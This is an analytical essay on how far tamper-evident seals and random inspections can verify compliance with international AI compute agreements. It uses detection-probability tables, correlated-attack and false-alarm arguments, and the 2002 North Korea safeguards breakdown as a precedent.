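In *Part II* of their flexHEG series, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that a host would probably struggle to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. They accept that attackers have reportedly broken some Cold War seals.

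Cankaya's argument combines three claims: useful cheating takes many chips, every opening risks leaving evidence, and a single discovery would do the host serious harm. It links them with a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that a covert adversary won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. A covert adversary can't keep attacking until something works, as one that doesn't mind getting caught could, because it has to succeed on every attempt. Even a fairly weak check might therefore deter it.

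### What a random sample can find

Suppose a site has *N* sealed trays and the host has defeated *d* of the seals. The inspector examines *n* seals at random and has a probability *p* of noticing a defeated seal when examining it. Each defeated seal has an *n*/*N* chance of landing in the sample, so the inspector finds it with probability *pn*/*N*. The chance of finding at least one of them is about

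1 − (1 − *pn*/*N*)^*d*.

The table gives the results for a site with 10,000 sealed trays, when the inspector examines 500.

| Chance of noticing a defeated seal (*p*) | 10 seals defeated | 100 seals defeated | 1,000 seals defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A host that opens 100 trays will probably get caught if inspectors notice half of the defeated seals they examine, but probably not if they notice only one in twenty. If they can't notice any, even examining all 10,000 seals won't reveal the tampering.

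On average, the inspector will notice *pnd*/*N* defeated seals. That number has to be about three for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 500 inspections, the inspector reaches that chance only if the host has defeated about 1.2% of its seals when *p* is 0.5, or 12% when *p* is 0.05.

Examining 50 seals with a *p* of 0.5 works as well as examining 500 with a *p* of 0.05. In about a week, one inspector could check 500 seals for five minutes each or 50 seals for 50 minutes each, so the slower method is better only if it makes the inspector more than ten times as likely to notice a defeat.

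These figures determine how much a clean inspection should change the inspector's mind. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 20% chance that the host has defeated 100 seals. Finding nothing wrong would reduce this to 2% if *p* is 0.5, but only to 16% if *p* is 0.05. Nobody has published a value of *p* for seals on AI servers, so an inspector wouldn't know which value to use.

The formula also assumes that the host can't predict or influence the sample. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cheater might report a few tampered devices as "lost" or otherwise unavailable for inspection. If the host had defeated 100 of 10,000 seals, a sample of 500 would include about five of them, and the host could claim that those five trays had been scrapped. The inspector should therefore require the host to report every removal before the sample is drawn, keep scrapped trays for examination, and treat a missing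 tray as a failed seal.

Large numbers don't protect the inspector's own equipment, because a data centre might have only a few network taps and a host might need to defeat the enclosure of just one. Even if the inspector examines every tap on every visit, the chance of detection is only *p*. The taps should therefore get the best enclosures and the most careful examinations, even if the trays get cheap seals.

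### How many trays a cheater has to open

Petrie and Aarne report that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 in 56 days. At four accelerators per tray, 2,048 accelerators would fill 512 trays. The table shows how likely an inspector would be to catch a host that opened that many trays if the inspector checked 500 seals in total.

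| Where the 512 trays are | Detection if *p* is 0.5 | Detection if *p* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 25,000 sealed trays | 99% | 40% |
| Spread across ten such sites | 40% | 5% |

Both models are old by the standards of 2026, and a state trying to overtake its rivals would probably want many more chips. But the number needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes ways to get a capable model with less training, such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. For DeepSeek's model, that would mean about five trays for 56 days. Even with a *p* of 0.5, an inspector who checked 500 of 25,000 seals would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

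Spreading the work across sites used to be difficult because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data. The same paper reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, a host could open a few trays in each of many halls and use them together without the fast cables that an inspector might notice.

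Opening hundreds of trays may not take a large conspiracy either. At an hour per tray, three technicians could open 512 in about a month. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a company would probably involve only a few trusted employees in physical tampering because of the risk of whistleblowers, whereas a state might use hundreds of specialists. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make technical changes to cars to cheat on emissions tests.

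The host would also have to run the secret work and hide its electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors would have more chances to detect the work at this stage, but those chances depend on meters, taps and informants, not on the seals.

The claim that cheating takes many chips is fairly strong for a rule against very large training runs, but weak for a rule against fine-tuning or running an existing dangerous model.

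### One attack that works on every seal

The formula assumes that each defeated seal carries an independent risk of detection, but a host that has learned to defeat one seal without leaving a trace can probably defeat a thousand more the same way.

Suppose an inspectorate estimates that *p* is 0.05. This could mean that every defeated seal has a 5% chance of looking wrong. But it could also mean that there is a 90% chance that the host has perfected its attack and a 10% chance that its work looks wrong half the time. The average is the same, but the chance of catching the host is very different:

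| Seals defeated out of 10,000, with 500 inspected | Each seal is a separate 5% risk | The host may have a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the chance of detection can't exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no inspection of this kind would catch the host.

The host would also have a good idea of which situation it was in. Cankaya notes that an attacker can secretly test attacks on copies of the equipment and use only the most reliable ones. If the host defeated 300 practice seals and its own examiners found nothing wrong with any of them, it could be 95% confident that *p* was below 1%. Defeating 100 real seals would then carry less than a 5% risk of detection. A state could easily run 300 rehearsals, since most attacks in the Los Alamos tests took only minutes.

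This makes a good inspection record hard to interpret. An inspector would find seals that looked intact whether the host had left them alone for lack of a reliable attack or had opened hundreds with an undetectable one.

A weakness built in during design or manufacture would have the same effect. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might help design the enclosures later used to monitor it, and could make them vulnerable to a particular laser attack. Every copy would then have the same flaw.

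**Using more than one type of seal** can help, and it is better to put two types on every tray than to put one type on half the trays and the other type on the rest. If the types are split, a host that can defeat only one type can still open the trays that have it. If every tray has both, the host must defeat both. Suppose it has a 50% chance of having perfected an attack on each type, and success with one doesn't help with the other. It then has only a 25% chance of being able to defeat both. Alternatively, the inspector could use seals that look the same from outside but have different features hidden inside. Even if the host had examined samples of both versions in advance, it wouldn't know which one was on a particular tray.

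**Taking some seals to a laboratory** helps because the host can't easily rehearse against an examination whose methods it doesn't know. Suppose the host has defeated 100 of 10,000 seals and the inspector examines 500. On-site checks notice 5% of defeated seals (*p* = 0.05), and the laboratory notices 80%. The inspector has a 22% chance of catching the host if it checks all 500 on site, 47% if it sends 50 of them to the laboratory, and 63% if it sends 100.

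An inspectorate could store used seals so that its laboratory can examine them again as techniques improve. Cankaya recommends keeping records of computer activity so that inspectors can reanalyse them with better software, which forces a cheater to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. A seal repair that looks perfect in 2027 might be obvious under a new kind of scanner in 2032, although discovering it five years late may be of little practical use.

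Laboratory examination has limits too. The Los Alamos team couldn't think of any way to detect about 15% of its own attacks, and a state would try to find attacks of that kind.

### Five suspicious seals in every round

Some seals will look wrong even if the host is honest. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of genuine seals, a round of 500 inspections will produce five false alarms on average, and fewer than one round in a hundred will produce none.

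The inspector therefore can't treat one suspicious seal as proof of cheating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the host has defeated 100 of its 10,000 seals, and that *p* is 0.5. A cheating host would add only two or three suspicious seals to the usual five. The chance that any one suspicious seal had really been defeated would be about 5%.

Counting the suspicious seals doesn't solve the problem. A cheating host would produce seven or eight on average, but an honest one would produce at least seven in about a quarter of rounds. If the inspector accused the host only after finding ten or more, an honest host would still be accused in about 3% of rounds. With two rounds a year at each of 30 sites, that is about two false accusations a year. That threshold would also reduce the chance of catching the cheating host from 92% to about 22%.

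The 92% in the original calculation is thus only the chance that an inspector notices a defeated seal. The chance of showing that the host cheated would come close to 92% only if inspectors had a reliable way to investigate each suspicious seal.

Inspectors could start by examining the seal in a laboratory and comparing the tray's repair record with camera footage. If the results were inconclusive, they could open the tray and check its boards, then inspect several hundred more seals at the same site. Opening the tray might reveal a changed board or a new cable but not a forbidden training run, so the investigation would depend heavily on records from other equipment.

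Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate violation. If the host can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the threat of discovery no longer deters cheating, but an inspector who treats every fault as deliberate will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

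Cankaya proposes testing the system before the agreement begins, to learn what typical false alarms look like and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either technical error or cheating. Cankaya leaves the details open and asks specialists in other kinds of arms control for ideas.

A procedure agreed in advance would help most if it put some of the burden on the host, for example by requiring it either to provide uninterrupted camera footage of any tray with a suspicious seal or to leave the tray switched off until inspectors had verified it again. An honest host would lose the use of about five trays at a time, which is a small loss, while a cheating host would lose the use of the trays it had opened, even if nobody could prove what it had done.

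Frequent repairs make it harder for an inspector to rely on seals, because a host could pass off some secret openings as repairs. Technicians at a large site might open between a few and several dozen server trays a day.

### How far to rely on seals

Petrie and Aarne think a system can be vulnerable to some attacks as long as it makes cheating more trouble than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances, with help from intelligence agencies, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They give the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect but useful verification. It is an awkward example because the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

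*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three kinds of attacker. Companies would mostly attack software and firmware. Well-funded groups without state backing might physically attack selected devices. States could edit a chip's circuits or probe them directly, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive. The paper therefore recommends tamper-evident protection like the IAEA's, which should leave evidence for an inspector to find later.

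The cost argument is convincing for chips but much less so for seals. Editing a chip's circuits takes a specialised laboratory, while the Los Alamos team defeated most seals with cheap tools and could attack another of the same design for less than a dollar. The argument works best when the host has to both defeat a seal and alter a protected chip, because altering chips is slow and expensive work that must be repeated on every unit. A host that opens a tray to use an ordinary accelerator only has to defeat the seal.

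The paper also warns that supply-chain attacks do scale, because a hidden weakness can spread to a whole production run. It rates physical inspection as possible now, but cites auditing researchers who say the most demanding level of assurance, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, isn't yet feasible. A seal is far easier to take apart than a modern chip, so inspectors could begin with the seals.

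An "IAEA-like" standard would involve much more than seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources, such as publications and other governments. A discrepancy can reveal a problem that no single tool would detect. Krawec recommends similarly overlapping sources for AI. Some of these could begin soon, such as a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments. Mandatory hardware inventories would be harder because they would need an international body that doesn't exist.

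Cankaya relies on seals the least, and thinks it may never be possible to rule out tampering by a state without guarding the hardware. Inspectors would check seals at random, while other people and equipment continuously monitored the outer perimeter, the inspector's cables, who entered the data centre and which devices they touched.

The emphasis on continuous monitoring makes sense because cameras could cover all 10,000 trays, while a sample of 500 seals covers only 5% of them. If cameras and guards had a 3% chance of noticing each secret opening, they would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 100 openings. As with seals, this assumes that the chance of detecting each opening is independent of the others. A host that learned to feed false pictures to the cameras could hide all the openings at once.

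That danger is serious because the host owns the building. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, say that protecting cameras in such a building is a largely unsolved problem, since the host often has unsupervised access to them. They also question the IAEA's practice of leaving its measuring equipment and calibration standards at inspected sites under seals they consider too weak. The agency has since introduced better cameras and seals, but an AI inspectorate that left its equipment in a rival's data centre would face the same problem.

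Johnston and Warner doubt that adding layers always helps. One of their warning signs of "Security Theater" is new technology added to old technology whose main weakness hasn't been fixed. Two different seals on the front of a tray won't help if an intruder can go in through the back. A seal and a camera are a better combination because different attacks defeat them, but they could fail together if they depended on a computer that the host had tampered with.

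Several of Johnston and Warner's other warning signs fit current AI proposals. The developers badly want the technology to work, and there is great urgency to deploy it. Petrie and Aarne, for example, aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. But some proposals also include precautions that Johnston and Warner want. Cankaya clearly defines the adversary and invites readers to find faults in the design, and Petrie and Aarne recommend attacks by outside specialists.

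Johnston and Warner think security theatre can be useful. It can build trust between states, reassure the public and be a first step towards stricter measures. It can also give inspectors a reason to enter a facility, where they may learn more from informal observations and conversations than from the seals. An inspector checking 500 seals in a data centre might notice an undeclared cable or a room that the staff don't want to discuss.

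Security theatre is dangerous when governments mistake it for real security. Johnston and Warner recommend starting vulnerability assessments early, repeating them, and not letting a device's developers decide whether to use it. For AI seals, the assessors should also estimate *p* through blind tests of ordinary inspectors. Without that estimate, a government could choose any figure between 0% and 92% for the same inspection plan.

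I think seals are best used as one cheap layer in a system that would still be worth having if all the seals failed.

### When the host doesn't mind getting caught

Under the rule Cankaya uses, a 92% chance of detection deters a host if the penalty is slightly larger than the gain the host expects. At 22%, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 times the gain, and at 2%, about 40 times. A state that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military advantage might not consider any penalty large enough.

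Johnston and Maerli give several reasons to expect small penalties for cheating on a treaty. Someone who breaks into a nuclear facility risks prison or death, but people who cheat under secret orders from their own government face little personal danger. The state itself may escape sanctions by bargaining, stalling or promising to behave better. Inspectors may not find the evidence until months after the event, and governments will then study it at length. Because an accusation has serious political consequences, governments will demand stronger proof.

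A seal can do little when a state breaks it openly, as North Korea did in December 2002. North Korea had agreed with the United States to freeze a reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors had been in the country continuously since 1994 to monitor the freeze. In October 2002, the US government said that North Korea had admitted to having a secret uranium enrichment programme. The seals at Yongbyon could not have detected such a programme.

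The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December | North Korea asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and threatens to act alone if it doesn't |
| 21 December | North Korea cuts most of the seals at the reactor |
| 22 December | It cuts all the seals at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contain a significant amount of plutonium |
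| 23–24 December | It removes seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants |
| 27 December | It tells the inspectors to leave |

The IAEA repeatedly asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place and offered to send experts to discuss which seals could come off. North Korea refused, and the IAEA later reported that North Korean officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. The last two inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

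The IAEA knew that North Korea had cut the seals deliberately, and when, and reported within days that it could no longer verify that North Korea wasn't diverting nuclear material. But it could not put the seals back without North Korea's permission. According to the Acronym Institute's account of the crisis, the IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February, 53 days after North Korea cut the first seals. North Korea had said that it would restart the reactor within one to two months.

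DeepSeek's V3 training run took 56 days. A host that openly cut the seals on its servers could complete a run of that length in about the time it took to bring North Korea's case before the Security Council, even if the inspector knew on the first day. To make an early warning useful, the parties would have to agree beforehand on a response that could begin within days, such as a halt to chip exports. They could also store idle accelerators in a third country, where the host couldn't cut the seals and send the inspectors home.
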